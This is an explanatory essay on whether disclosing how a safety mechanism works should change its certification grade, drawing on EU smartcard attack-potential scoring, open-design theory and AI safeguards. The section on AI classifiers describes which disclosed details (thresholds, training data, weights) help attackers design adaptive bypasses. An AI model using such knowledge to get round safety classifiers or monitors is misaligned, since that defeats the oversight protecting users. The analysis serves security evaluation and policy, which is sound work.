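# Should publishing how an AI safety mechanism works change its assurance rating?

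## What a safety mechanism, a rating and a disclosure are

Security certification lets buyers rely on a product they cannot inspect themselves. The developer submits the product, an independent laboratory examines and attacks it, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, in some schemes with a grade. The main international framework is the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating IT products such as routers, smartcards and operating systems. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's survey of how such evaluations go wrong. Some officials would like something similar for AI. The US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested in *Market Development* (2024) that a market for trustworthy AI could grow if someone could grade or certify AI systems. Whoever designs such a scheme must decide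 what happens to the grade when a developer publishes how a safety mechanism works.

Publishing how a mechanism works can lower its grade under one established set of rules, which covers smartcard chips in the EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria scheme. The rules appear in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added this version to the scheme's applicable documents in December 2025. An evaluator adds up points for the effort an attack takes, including time, expertise, chip samples and equipment, and the total is called the attack potential. One part of it, the knowledge factor, depends on how closely the developer guards the design information the attack needs.

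Suppose two companies sell the same chip. The easiest attack on it takes 25 points' worth of time, skill, samples and equipment, and also requires one piece of design information. The first company has published its whole design, so the evaluator adds no points for the knowledge factor, and the chip's 25 points earn the grade Moderate. The second company restricts the same information to teams with a strict need to know, so the evaluator adds 6 points, and the total of 31 earns the top grade, High. Those 6 points are a credit for secrecy, meaning a rise in a rating that exists only because the developer withholds design information. If the second company published its design, its chip would also belong in the Moderate band, even though the chip itself had not changed.

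The rules are meant to work this way. ENISA foresaw chips built on public source designs and has evaluators class those designs as public or, at most, restricted, which is worth 2 points. OpenTitan is roughly this kind of chip. *SYNFI* (2022) describes it as the first open-source root-of-trust chip (the component the rest of a device relies on to start up securely) and notes that attackers can study an open design too.

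The six points have some basis, because an attacker without the design must put effort into stealing it, paying an insider for it or working it out from the chip. But the points also depend on how well the developer guards its documents, and a leak can eliminate them without any change to the chips in use.

### Safety mechanisms and their details

A safety mechanism is a technical measure, in software or hardware, meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. A safeguard is a safety mechanism in or around a deployed model. One example is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Another is a classifier, usually a second, smaller model, that scores the deployed model's input or output and blocks text that scores above a set threshold. A third is account monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations.

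Hardware mechanisms are mostly still proposals. In *Part II* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding two components to AI chips: a processor that monitors how the chip is used and checks this against agreed rules, and an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response. They want the system to be open source and auditable, so that rival developers or states could check that it has no backdoor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats full openness as a condition for all parties to trust the system. But if an evaluator scored such a device by the smartcard rules, it would lose any points for a secret design because of the openness that makes it acceptable to both sides. Petrie and Aarne also found little public information about the defences of the top-rated tamper-resistant enclosures on sale,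 which they attribute to security by obscurity being common in the field.

Implementation details are facts about how a mechanism is built and configured, such as its architecture, thresholds, training data, rules and source code. "Publishing how it works" can mean releasing anything from very few of these details to nearly all of them. For a classifier that screens requests to a chat model, the possibilities are roughly as follows.

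| Detail | What it is | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The fact that a classifier screens requests | Small, since a blocked request gives it away |
| Scope and placement | The topics it covers, and whether it scores requests, replies or both | Shows where there is no screening |
| Architecture | For example a separate language model, or a small add-on that reads the main model's internal signals | Suggests which kinds of attack to try |
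| Threshold | The score above which it blocks | Shows how far a request must be disguised, if the attacker can estimate scores |
| Training data | The examples that taught it what to block | Points to languages and phrasings it has rarely met |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained classifier | Allows unlimited practice on a private copy, out of the developer's sight |

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence, and disclosing most of the items in the lower rows makes such an attack easier to design. The order of the rows is only approximate. For instance, a threshold alone helps an attacker very little, but a threshold together with the weights lets the attacker work out exactly which inputs will pass. Classifying mechanisms only as "open" or "secret" hides these differences, since two developers who both claim to have published their classifier may have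 disclosed very different amounts.

### Three things a grade can measure

People use "assurance rating" loosely, for at least three quantities.

The grade in the chip example is a resistance rating, which measures how much effort an attacker needs to defeat a mechanism. The evaluator looks for attack paths, which are complete ways of defeating the mechanism, from first studying it to succeeding. The evaluator then bases the grade on the path that takes the least effort.

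An assurance level grades how thoroughly somebody checked a claim, and so how much confidence the claim deserves. The Common Criteria long used Evaluation Assurance Levels for this, though Patel notes that the American scheme has replaced them with one fixed set of requirements per product category. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for AI companies. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, but the company's systems are not necessarily harder to attack.

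Openness is how much the developer tells the public, whatever the facts turn out to be.

Suppose a developer protects a chatbot with a list of forbidden words and publishes the list, the code and every setting. Openness is almost complete. Resistance is close to zero because a user can get past the filter by misspelling a word. Confidence is also low because no outsider has checked anything. If a laboratory then spends a month examining the filter and confirms the developer's claim that it stops only accidental misuse, confidence in that claim becomes high, but the filter remains just as easy to bypass.

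Publishing how a mechanism works increases openness by definition. It may also raise confidence, if competent outsiders examine the mechanism. Its effect on resistance is contested, because attackers gain information they lacked, while the developer may hear of weaknesses and repair them. In the chip example, the laboratory examined both products equally thoroughly, so confidence was the same for each and only the resistance rating differed. A scheme that combined openness, confidence and resistance into one letter grade would hide this from the buyer.

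Lowering a mechanism's rating because its details were published could also give developers a reason to keep quiet, even when outside scrutiny would have improved the product. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government unit for responsible technology, includes a warning about measurements that reward the wrong behaviour. It is harder to establish how strongly certification discourages openness in practice. In CCC's *Lessons from Building an Open-Architecture Secure Element*, a talk about designing a security chip in the open, engineers list certification requirements among the limits on openness, along with export control and other firms' intellectual property. That is one project's experience, and "certification requirements" may cover much more than points for secrecy.

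### Who learns what

Publication is disclosure to anyone, including attackers. Controlled disclosure is disclosure to named parties, such as assessors, under binding limits on use and onward sharing. The smartcard rules treat the two differently. A developer may show its entire design to the authorised laboratory and certification body, and the design keeps its classification as if nobody outside had seen it. The second chip company therefore loses no points by showing its design to its evaluators. ENISA also distinguishes between handing information over, after which the developer no longer controls its use, and granting access to information that stays under the developer's control.

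So experts can examine a design that is kept secret from the public, and an argument for showing them a mechanism is not by itself an argument for publishing it. Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction. They argue that public transparency cannot produce well-founded trust in the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

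What the developer discloses matters as much as who receives it. A design describes how the mechanism works, while a flaw is a specific weakness that lets an attacker through, such as a phrasing that a classifier never catches. Publishing an unrepaired flaw gives attackers most of an attack path, whereas a published design still has to be studied and may or may not contain a flaw. A developer can publish the design while asking researchers to report flaws privately.

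A key is a secret value, such as a password or a signing key, that the developer can replace without rebuilding the product. ENISA scores an attacker's use of chips with known secret values separately from knowledge of the design. The same distinction underlies the open design principle that a system should stay secure even when attackers know everything about it except its replaceable keys.

AI safeguards don't fit this division well. A classifier's threshold is like a key in that a developer can change it in minutes. But a stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, while a request that gets past the old threshold by a wide margin will probably get past the new one too. The classifier's weights are even less like a key, because replacing them means retraining the classifier, and the new version may fail on the same requests.

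### Who does what in a certification

*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) names three main roles in a Common Criteria certification. They belong to the developer, the evaluation laboratory and the certification body; the buyer comes in at the end. Leaving aside variations between countries, the work goes like this:

1. The developer writes a Security Target, which states what the product claims to do and which parts of it the evaluation will cover, and assembles the design documents.
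2. The laboratory sets up the product by following the developer's own guides, tests it, searches for vulnerabilities and records the grounds for each verdict in an Evaluation Technical Report. For a new smartcard chip ENISA expects about three person-months of testing, on top of the vulnerability analysis.
3. The developer may challenge the attack scores. If the developer and the laboratory cannot agree, the certification body decides.
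4. The certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.
5. The buyer reads the certificate, the Security Target and a Certification Report. These are public, and the European Commission now requires ENISA to post the Security Target for every certificate under the EU scheme.

The evaluators explain how they calculated the attack potential in the Evaluation Technical Report, which stays private. A buyer can therefore learn that a chip resists attackers of High potential without learning that six of its 31 points came from keeping its design documents secret. Patel also recounts a complaint by security economists that the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives both an interest in a good result.

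According to Patel, a certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and does not mean the product is free of vulnerabilities. It reflects the product's security at the time of evaluation, so a rating that depends on secrecy could become outdated if the design leaks a year later. Under the EU rules, a change in the threat environment can prompt a reassessment of an unchanged product, after which the certification body may confirm or withdraw the certificate. A leaked design could plausibly count as such a change, but someone would have to notice the leak first.

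Audits, indices and certificates are different instruments, although press releases tend to blur them. An audit is an investigation that ends in a report of findings. For leading AI companies, Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous third-party verification of safety and security claims, together with an evaluation against relevant standards, using non-public information. Auditors may examine the whole organisation, including its staff and decisions, whereas a certificate records that a defined product met defined requirements. In a published index, a third party compares companies or products against a fixed list of questions, often using only public documents, and no attack testing is required. Publishing a classifier's design could therefore raise a developer's standing in an index that counts disclosures and lower it in a resistance rating with a knowledge factor.

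## The principle that a design should stay safe when it is known

The open design principle comes from military cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs argued that the French army was making a serious mistake by encrypting its messages with a code dictionary, which every sender and recipient needed to have. He set out six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would share over a long period. Three were uncontroversial: the cipher should work over the telegraph, one person should be able to carry and operate it, and it should be easy to use. Two others were that it should be unbreakable in practice and that users should be able to memorise its key and change it at will. The second requirement on his list, which made him famous, was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

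Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key. He worried about how many people had to hold these things. Even if every clerk were honest, any battle involving a holder could expose the system, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could use it. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. An Austrian colonel had improved an old device, a metal plate with holes that scrambles the order of letters. Kerckhoffs thought the improved version looked unbreakable but still judged it unfit for war because it depended on secrecy.

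The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the requirement as the maxim "The enemy knows the system being used". Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), extended it from ciphers to computers, calling it "open design". In the passage reproduced in Shostack's *Friday Star Wars*, they say that protection should depend on attackers lacking specific keys or passwords, not on their ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, they argue, and a sceptical user can check that the system is good enough for their purpose.

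A developer can follow the principle without publishing anything, as long as it designs the mechanism on the assumption that attackers know how it works.

### Why keys are treated differently

The principle allows a system to depend on a secret key but not on a secret design, because an evaluator can calculate how much work it takes to guess a key. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) describes a toy cipher that replaces letters with consecutive numbers, where the key is the number that stands for A. There are only 26 possible keys, so anyone who knows the method can try them all in a few minutes. Modern ciphers also have public methods, but their keys are much longer. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and each extra digit doubles the number. There is no such calculation for a design, because attackers steal designs, buy them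 or work them out from the product rather than guessing at random.

A leaked key also does less damage than a leaked design. A key usually belongs to one user or device, so its loss exposes only that user or device, whereas a leaked design exposes every customer at once. The owner can also replace a lost key. Because a key is small, its owner can keep it in one well-guarded place. Bellovin, a computer scientist writing on a network operators' mailing list, described encryption as a trade in which the user accepts the risk of losing a key in exchange for not having to guard the whole communication line, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of wire.

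Kerckhoffs was more cautious about relying on key changes than his followers have been. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on during a long campaign. His warning also applies to products. A signing key that a manufacturer has burned into a million chips is replaceable only in theory, so an evaluator should ask how the owner would replace it in practice.

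### The argument for assuming a known design

Applied to certification, the principle suggests that an evaluator should rate a mechanism as if attackers already knew its design. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers will sooner or later learn the design.
2. The developer cannot make them forget it, and replacing the design in every product is slow or impossible.
3. Outsiders who study a design find flaws that the developer and its evaluators missed, and secrecy keeps those outsiders away.
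4. Buyers rely on a rating for years and cannot tell whether the secret is still safe.

If all four hold, a rating should count only the strength the mechanism would keep if its design leaked.

Designs do leak. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the usual routes. Kerckhoffs mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. Bellovin mentions a working assumption that the first unit of any new encryption device goes straight to the Kremlin. But a leak may take a long time. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), describes the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design was fairly obscure, and few people outside the payment industry looked at it. The processors had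 been around for some 20 years before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000.

The first premise is about probability. If a chip design has a 5% chance of leaking each year, it has a 77% chance of staying secret for five years and a 60% chance of staying secret for ten. If the chip needed its secrecy points to reach the grade High, buyers would have roughly a one in four chance of relying on an outdated grade after five years. The score could include a discount for this risk, but nobody has a well-founded figure to use in place of 5%. Evaluators can attack a chip in the laboratory, but they can only inspect the procedures for guarding its documents.

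How far the second premise holds depends on the product. A chip's design is fixed in silicon, so after a leak the manufacturer can only wait for customers to buy new chips. But a developer can change software on its own servers in a day. If the developer can change the secret detail easily and often, and the change makes the attackers' knowledge useless, the detail is close to being a key and the case against crediting it is weaker.

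The claim about outside scrutiny also has a long history. Kerckhoffs complained that French scholars and professors were recommending ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he partly blamed the lack of any serious published work on codebreaking. The modern version of the claim is the open-source slogan that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is more secure only if people study it and the developers fix what they find. Whether outsiders find flaws that laboratories miss is an empirical question, and the history of certified products is better evidence on it than a slogan.

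Controlled disclosure can supply some of this scrutiny without publication, but Anderson doubts that it is a full substitute. In his experience, evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after release, including competitors and students seeking glory. For example, after Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

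The fourth premise seems the most secure. A thief who copies a design document leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft, let alone the buyer. Aitel (2004), a security researcher arguing with Swire on a mailing list, similarly said that people notice when someone steals their chair but often don't notice when someone breaks into their computer.

The premises about leaks support leaving secrecy out of the score. The premise about scrutiny supports a different claim, that a scheme should avoid rewarding secrecy because the reward discourages publication. Someone who doubts that outsiders find many flaws can therefore still accept the case against credit for secrecy. That case is strongest for products that stay in use for years, that the developer cannot change, and whose design many people know. It is much weaker for a mechanism that a small team runs on its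 own servers and changes often.

A rating that leaves secrecy out will understate how hard some products are to attack today. In the earlier example, the chip with the secret design would drop from 31 points to 25, the same as the published one, although an attacker starting now would find the secret chip harder to defeat. The grade would become a lower limit on the chip's resistance. For a buyer who can't monitor leaks, a grade that is too low usually does less harm than one that is too high.

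### Secrecy as a bonus and secrecy as a foundation

The weaker reading of the principle is that secrecy can make an attack harder, but a designer should not rely on it. Many programmers use the slogan "no security through obscurity" to mean something stronger, that secrecy adds no security. The stronger reading is false, because steganography, the practice of hiding the fact that a message exists, depends entirely on obscurity and sometimes works.

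Hall and colleagues defend the weaker reading. They accept that if a developer builds in the best available protections and also keeps the design secret, attackers may have more trouble finding weaknesses because they first have to work out how the system functions. They object to secrecy as the main protection, for two reasons. It creates a false sense of security, since the flaws are still there for anyone who finds them. It also indirectly weakens systems over time, because a vendor that hides its flaws has less pressure to fix them and other designers can't learn from its mistakes.

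The weaker reading is enough to justify a rating that gives no points for secrecy, but it doesn't justify taking points away from a developer that keeps its design confidential. It also doesn't require total disclosure. In another mailing-list reply to Swire, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) pointed out that supporters of disclosure do not want to disclose everything.

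Hall and colleagues also argue that security depends too much on context for any general certificate of "secure enough" to exist. They say developers should instead publish a threat model that states which attacks a system is meant to withstand, the assumptions behind that claim, and which attacks it does not cover. By that standard, if a grade holds only while attackers lack the design, the published assumptions should include that. The smartcard rules don't meet this standard for buyers, because the points breakdown stays in the private evaluation report.

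They think much of this experience carries over to AI. AI systems are also too complex to specify completely, so developers should state clearly what their safety claims leave out. AI companies should welcome outside researchers and agree on procedures for reporting flaws. Many companies currently forbid the necessary testing in their terms of service. Because people often can't opt out of AI systems that affect them, or understand how they work, the public needs institutions that can check the systems on its behalf.

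Hall and colleagues write about transparency in AI generally and don't say which details of a safeguard a developer should publish. Some of the differences they list between AI and computer security are reasons not to apply the principle directly to AI. Many AI systems, including the guardrails that developers add after training, optimise a measurable stand-in for the real goal. People who know the measure can game it, so publishing it may make the system less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because flaws in AI and biosecurity are both difficult to fix. If so, outside scrutiny would bring less benefit than it does for ordinary software, because finding a flaw that nobody can repair helps only attackers.

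### When a hidden defence works

In a 2001 draft, Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to explain why nobody expects a military base to publish the location of its booby traps, while security experts often insist that published software is safer. He traces the difference to how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each try, and how easily they can share what they learn. Defenders can also change the defence between attacks, which makes old knowledge useless. Swire sums up these factors as how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Secrecy helps most when attackers have learned nothing from earlier attempts.

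His standard example is a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. It works well against the first trespasser. If that person survives, or a friend sees the fall, everyone soon knows to walk around it. The owner can restore the surprise by digging several pits, or filling in old ones and digging new ones at unpredictable times. The table compares the pit with software that blocks messages according to hidden rules, such as a spam filter.

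| Factor | Covered pit | Filter in a program the attacker owns | Filter on a company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Few, because each one may be fatal | Unlimited | Many, unless the company limits or closes accounts |
| Learning | The pit's location, if anyone survives or watches | Which messages pass, and with effort the rules themselves | Which messages pass, if the sender can tell |
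| Communication | Slow, though survivors can warn others | Immediate and worldwide | Immediate and worldwide |
| Changing the defence | The owner can move the pit | Users must install an update | The company can change the rules at any time |
| Value of secrecy | High at first, then low | Low | Between the two, depending on limits and changes |

Swire also imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze the program permanently. An attacker with a single copy has a one in twelve chance of choosing the safe way. An attacker with many copies can try each way in turn and will need six or seven attempts on average. Once that attacker posts the answer online, the next one needs a single attempt. Most of the benefit of changing a defence comes from making this shared knowledge useless. If the designer could move the safe way at random before every attempt, the first attacker would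 need twelve attempts on average, which is less than double. The second attacker would also need twelve, instead of one, because the first one's answer would be out of date.

Surveillance is the main exception to the rule that repeated attacks destroy secrecy. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera many times may learn nothing. For the same reason, the details of how user accounts are monitored may stay secret longer than those of a filter that visibly blocks requests.

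Aitel objected to the freezing program, arguing that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary and needs only one copy. Swire answered that this isn't possible when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only limited access. They seem to be right about different products, which is why the table separates the two filters. The distinction also matters for AI, because some safeguards run on a company's servers and others come with a model that anyone can download.

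The model is hard to turn into points. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called Swire's later version "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors only as high or low. An evaluator can use it to judge that secrecy is worth more for one product than another, but not whether it is worth two points or six. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* adds that competition gives developers a second, largely independent reason to keep designs secret. A scheme that gives credit for secrecy may therefore reward a company for hiding what it would have hidden from its rivals anyway.

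### When openness helps both sides equally

Anderson's 2005 chapter builds on a proof he first presented in 2002. It shows that, under standard assumptions about how testers find bugs, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

1. A large system starts with many bugs. Testers find the obvious ones first and fix each as they find it. After t hours of testing, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing halves the risk.
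2. Suppose that hiding the design makes each bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the design and the attackers don't, the attackers' chance of success per test falls to K/(λt).
3. If the testers also worked without the design, their t hours were worth only t/λ hours. The two effects cancel, and the chance is K/t again.

If λ is 5, for example, a bug that used to take 10 minutes to find takes 50. This slows attackers and testers equally.

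The result depends on who does the testing. Anderson considers commercial software, which dozens of employees test with the source code before tens of thousands of outsiders test it without. The outsiders do so much testing that the employees' advantage hardly matters. A small extension of his formula shows the effect of outside testing. Let insiders test for t hours with the design, and outsiders who report what they find test for u hours. The attackers' chance of success is then K/(λt + u) if the design is secret and K/(t + u) if it is public. Take λ = 4 and t = 1,000 hours. With 100,000 hours of outside testing, secrecy lowers the attackers' chance of success by only about 3%. With no outside testing, secrecy lowers it by 75%.

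A certified chip is probably closer to the second case, because a laboratory tests it with access to the full design and far fewer people probe chips than desktop software. So Anderson's formula, which people often cite against secrecy, also provides one of the better arguments for giving secrecy credit. With these numbers, publication would be better than secrecy only if it attracted more than 3,000 extra hours of testing by people who report what they find. That may well happen for a popular open-source chip but seems unlikely for an obscure one.

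Anderson stresses that the assumptions are demanding. There must be many bugs, they must be independent of one another, testers must find them at random, and the developer must fix them at once. In practice developers are slow. According to research that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Bugs can also be related, so that one discovery leads to many others, as happened with the bank PIN processors. Many more attacks soon followed the first published ones, and the technology became largely ineffective. The years without published attacks had been poor evidence of strength, because hardly anyone had been looking for them.

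Other departures from the model favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect others to read their code, which lowers K. Users of open systems may also report problems more often and more usefully. Anderson intended his theorem to show which differences between particular systems decide whether openness helps, and he complained that readers took it to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. The assumption of immediate fixes fails for a chip that nobody can repair after sale. Publishing the design after sale may help attackers find flaws without helping the chip's current owners. Publishing before manufacture avoids this problem because the developer can still correct the design.

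### An institution that requires published designs

NIST, the US standards agency, takes the second course when it selects cryptographic algorithms. Hall and colleagues describe its multi-round competitions, in which every candidate must have a fully public description and NIST invites the whole research community to attack all of them. A secret algorithm is therefore excluded rather than given a lower score.

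Candidates sometimes fail public review. Researchers who broke a scheme called SIDH reported that their attack also worked against SIKE, a leading candidate among algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. It was better to find this out before adoption, because a later break would have forced users to replace the algorithm wherever they had installed it.

The rule is easier for NIST to apply than for a product certifier, for several reasons. An algorithm is compact and mathematical, and its method is cleanly separated from its key. Researchers gain prestige by breaking one, so NIST can expect plenty of outside testing. NIST also chooses among competing candidates and can reject any of them, whereas a certifier has to grade whatever product the developer submits. Hall and colleagues note that public testing of cryptographic tools has become standard practice even among companies that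 keep their wider system designs secret. A product can therefore use a publicly tested cipher within a design that only the manufacturer and its laboratory have seen.

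## How attack-potential ratings give points for secrecy

Under the EU's smartcard rules, a secret design can raise a chip's grade, whereas NIST would disqualify an encryption algorithm with a secret design. The European Commission adopted a new version of ENISA's scoring document in December 2025. It applies to certifications that begin on or after 29 December, and laboratories may finish work already under way with the earlier version. ENISA now lists a final copy as the applicable one, though the February 2025 draft still carries a notice that the Commission has not yet adopted it.

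The grades also matter outside the scheme. In iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, the security measures correspond to the grades Moderate and High. The standard is meant to help manufacturers comply with EU cybersecurity law, so a chip's drop from 25 points to 24, and out of Moderate, could make compliance harder for its manufacturer.

### How an evaluator scores an attack

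An evaluator scores each attack in two phases. Identification is the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds on the product. It produces a script, a step-by-step description of how to carry out the attack. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA tells evaluators to assume that a different attacker does this using the script, so exploitation often takes less time, skill and inside knowledge than identification. Companies that rely on certificates want to know how difficult each phase is, because an attack that was hard to invent may be easy to repeat once someone posts the script on the internet.

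For each phase, the evaluator picks one level per factor and adds up the points.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0, under a day 1, under a week 2, under a month 3, over a month 5 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, multiple experts 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, Restricted 2, Sensitive 4, Critical 6, Critical+ 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, "not practical" |
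| Copies of the product | Under 10: 0, under 30: 1, under 100: 2, over 100: 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, multiple bespoke 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Special test samples | Public 0, Restricted 2, Sensitive 5, Critical 9 | Not allowed |

An expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones to a new target, while a proficient attacker follows existing procedures and adjusts settings according to a manual. The level "multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Evaluators rate equipment mainly by its purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. Laboratories rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, so the evaluator often must estimate how long the full attack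 would take. If solid measurements show that identification would take over four months, the evaluator can give 6 points for time instead of 5.

An attack with several steps gets one score for the whole path. If two steps need the same kind of expert, the evaluator adds 5 points for expertise, not 10.

A total of 0–15 points earns no rating, 16–20 earns Basic, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic, 25–30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. The evaluator can also enter "not practical" for a factor, meaning that no attacker could usefully carry out the attack. One such entry makes the rating High, regardless of the other points. Whether an attack takes too long to be practical depends on how people use the product. If the operator of an online system deactivates a lost card's keys within days, an attack that takes a week is not practical. But if the card contains keys that work across the whole system, an attack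 may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

### What the knowledge factor counts

ENISA sorts design information by how the developer protects it. The points below are for identification.

| Class | Who can see the information | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, or any customer without further conditions | 0 |
| Restricted | The developer, and other organisations that have signed a non-disclosure agreement | 2 |
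| Sensitive | Particular teams at the developer, using IT systems that evaluators have checked | 4 |
| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know, on secure sites that can detect and prevent attacks | 6 |
| Critical+ | A few individuals, each bound by a personal undertaking | 9 |
| Not practical | Nobody outside highly secured IT systems on such sites | High rating |

Outsiders may see Sensitive or Critical information if they have a strict need to know and a specific contract. Critical+ information normally stays on the developer's premises, and the developer must consult the certification body before sharing it with anyone outside. Practical obstacles also help protect it. A modern chip's design files are enormous and may be readable only with the developer's own software, so ENISA expects that even a thief with an insider's help would take so long to copy anything useful that somebody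 would probably notice.

The evaluator gives points only for information that the attack needs, so a developer earns no points for guarding other documents. If the attack needs several documents, only the most closely guarded one counts. Information needed for identification doesn't count again for exploitation, since the script includes whatever the second attacker has to know.

Publishing the design lowers its class to Public or at most Restricted. Showing it to the authorised laboratory and certification body does not change the class, because those bodies have had to prove they can protect it. A developer that published the architecture but withheld the physical layout would presumably keep its points for any attack that needs the layout.

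The "not practical" class is harder to defend than the others. Read literally, it would give a High rating to an attack that a layman could finish in ten minutes if the attack needed information from this class. The developer's procedures would then almost entirely determine the rating, unless the evaluator found another attack that didn't need the information.

### Points for guarded test samples

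Evaluators sometimes test on special copies of a product. On an "open sample" they can run any test software or switch off some of the protections. On a "sample with known secrets" they can choose or learn a secret value, such as a PIN or key. These copies save a lot of time. A chip that detects an attack may disable itself permanently, so looking for weak spots with a laser can destroy many chips. With an open sample, the evaluator can first find the weak spots safely, then attack the real product there.

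A real attacker would have to steal such a sample or get one from an insider, so the evaluator adds points for how well the developer guards its samples. Open samples add 0 points if customers can get them without checks, 2 if they need a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if the developer limits the number and the recipients, and 9 if the samples never leave the developer. These points are added to the knowledge points, so an attack could in principle be given 18 points for secrecy, more than half of the 31 needed for High. If a company sold programmable copies of an open-source chip to anyone, an attack on that chip would be given none of these points.

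ENISA limits this credit by having the evaluator calculate the score both for an attacker who has the special samples and for one who doesn't, and normally use the lower total. If an attacker could do almost as well without a sample, guarding the samples adds little to the score. ENISA also has developers consider "sibling products", similar products on the market with fewer protections or more functions. An attacker who can practise on a sibling may not need the guarded sample.

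But the evaluator must enter "not practical" if the attack is not practical without the samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally states that users can't reach the function in question on products in the field. The rating is then High, even though the laboratory carried out the attack with the samples. If the developer later changes its statement, the product needs reassessment.

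### A worked example

Suppose a chip holds a secret key, and an attacker can extract it by disturbing the chip with a laser at exactly the right place and moment. Finding the place takes an expert over a month and requires the detailed circuit layout, which the developer classes as Critical+. It also requires a high-end focused ion beam, a bespoke machine that can cut and add wires inside a chip. Someone with a script of the attack can then repeat it in less than a day with a specialised laser workstation. Neither phase uses many chips or any special samples.

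| Factor | Attacker steals the secret design | Developer has published the design | Attacker recovers the design from the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Identification: knowledge | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification: equipment | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Exploitation: time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
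| Total | 33 | 24 | 28 |

If the evaluator considers only an attacker who steals the design, the attack gets 33 points and the chip is graded High. If the developer publishes the design, the same attack gets 24 points and the chip is graded Enhanced-Basic. Publication seems to have lowered the score by nine points and the rating by two grades.

Instead of stealing the design, a team could buy some chips, remove the layers one by one and reconstruct the circuit from images. This takes experts in reverse engineering as well as in laser attacks, so expertise rises from 5 points to 7. It also takes a second kind of bespoke equipment, so equipment rises from 5 points to 7. The team no longer needs any guarded information, which removes the 9 points for knowledge and brings the total to 28.

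The evaluator has to grade the chip on the attack path with the fewest points, so the secret chip should get 28 points and a grade of Moderate. Secrecy is then worth 4 points (28 minus 24), and publication lowers the grade by one level instead of two. An evaluator who overlooked reverse engineering would have graded the chip High, which would have been too high even while the design was secret.

ENISA's guidance on equipment states that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate. An evaluator who applied this to the published chip would raise its grade from Enhanced-Basic to Moderate, so both versions of the chip would have the same grade and the 4 points for secrecy would not affect the certificate.

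The estimate for reverse engineering matters just as much. If reverse engineering took more than four months, and solid measurements supported that figure, time would get 6 points instead of 5. Destroying between 30 and 100 chips would add 2 more points. The total would then be 31, and the secret chip would be back at High. An evaluator can therefore change the grade by making slightly different assumptions about a task the laboratory may never carry out in full.

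### How much secrecy is worth

Let B be the points for an attack when the attacker already has the design, K the points for the guarded information, and R the extra points for recovering that information in some other way. The attacker will choose whichever of K and R is smaller:

- With a secret design, the score is B + min(K, R).
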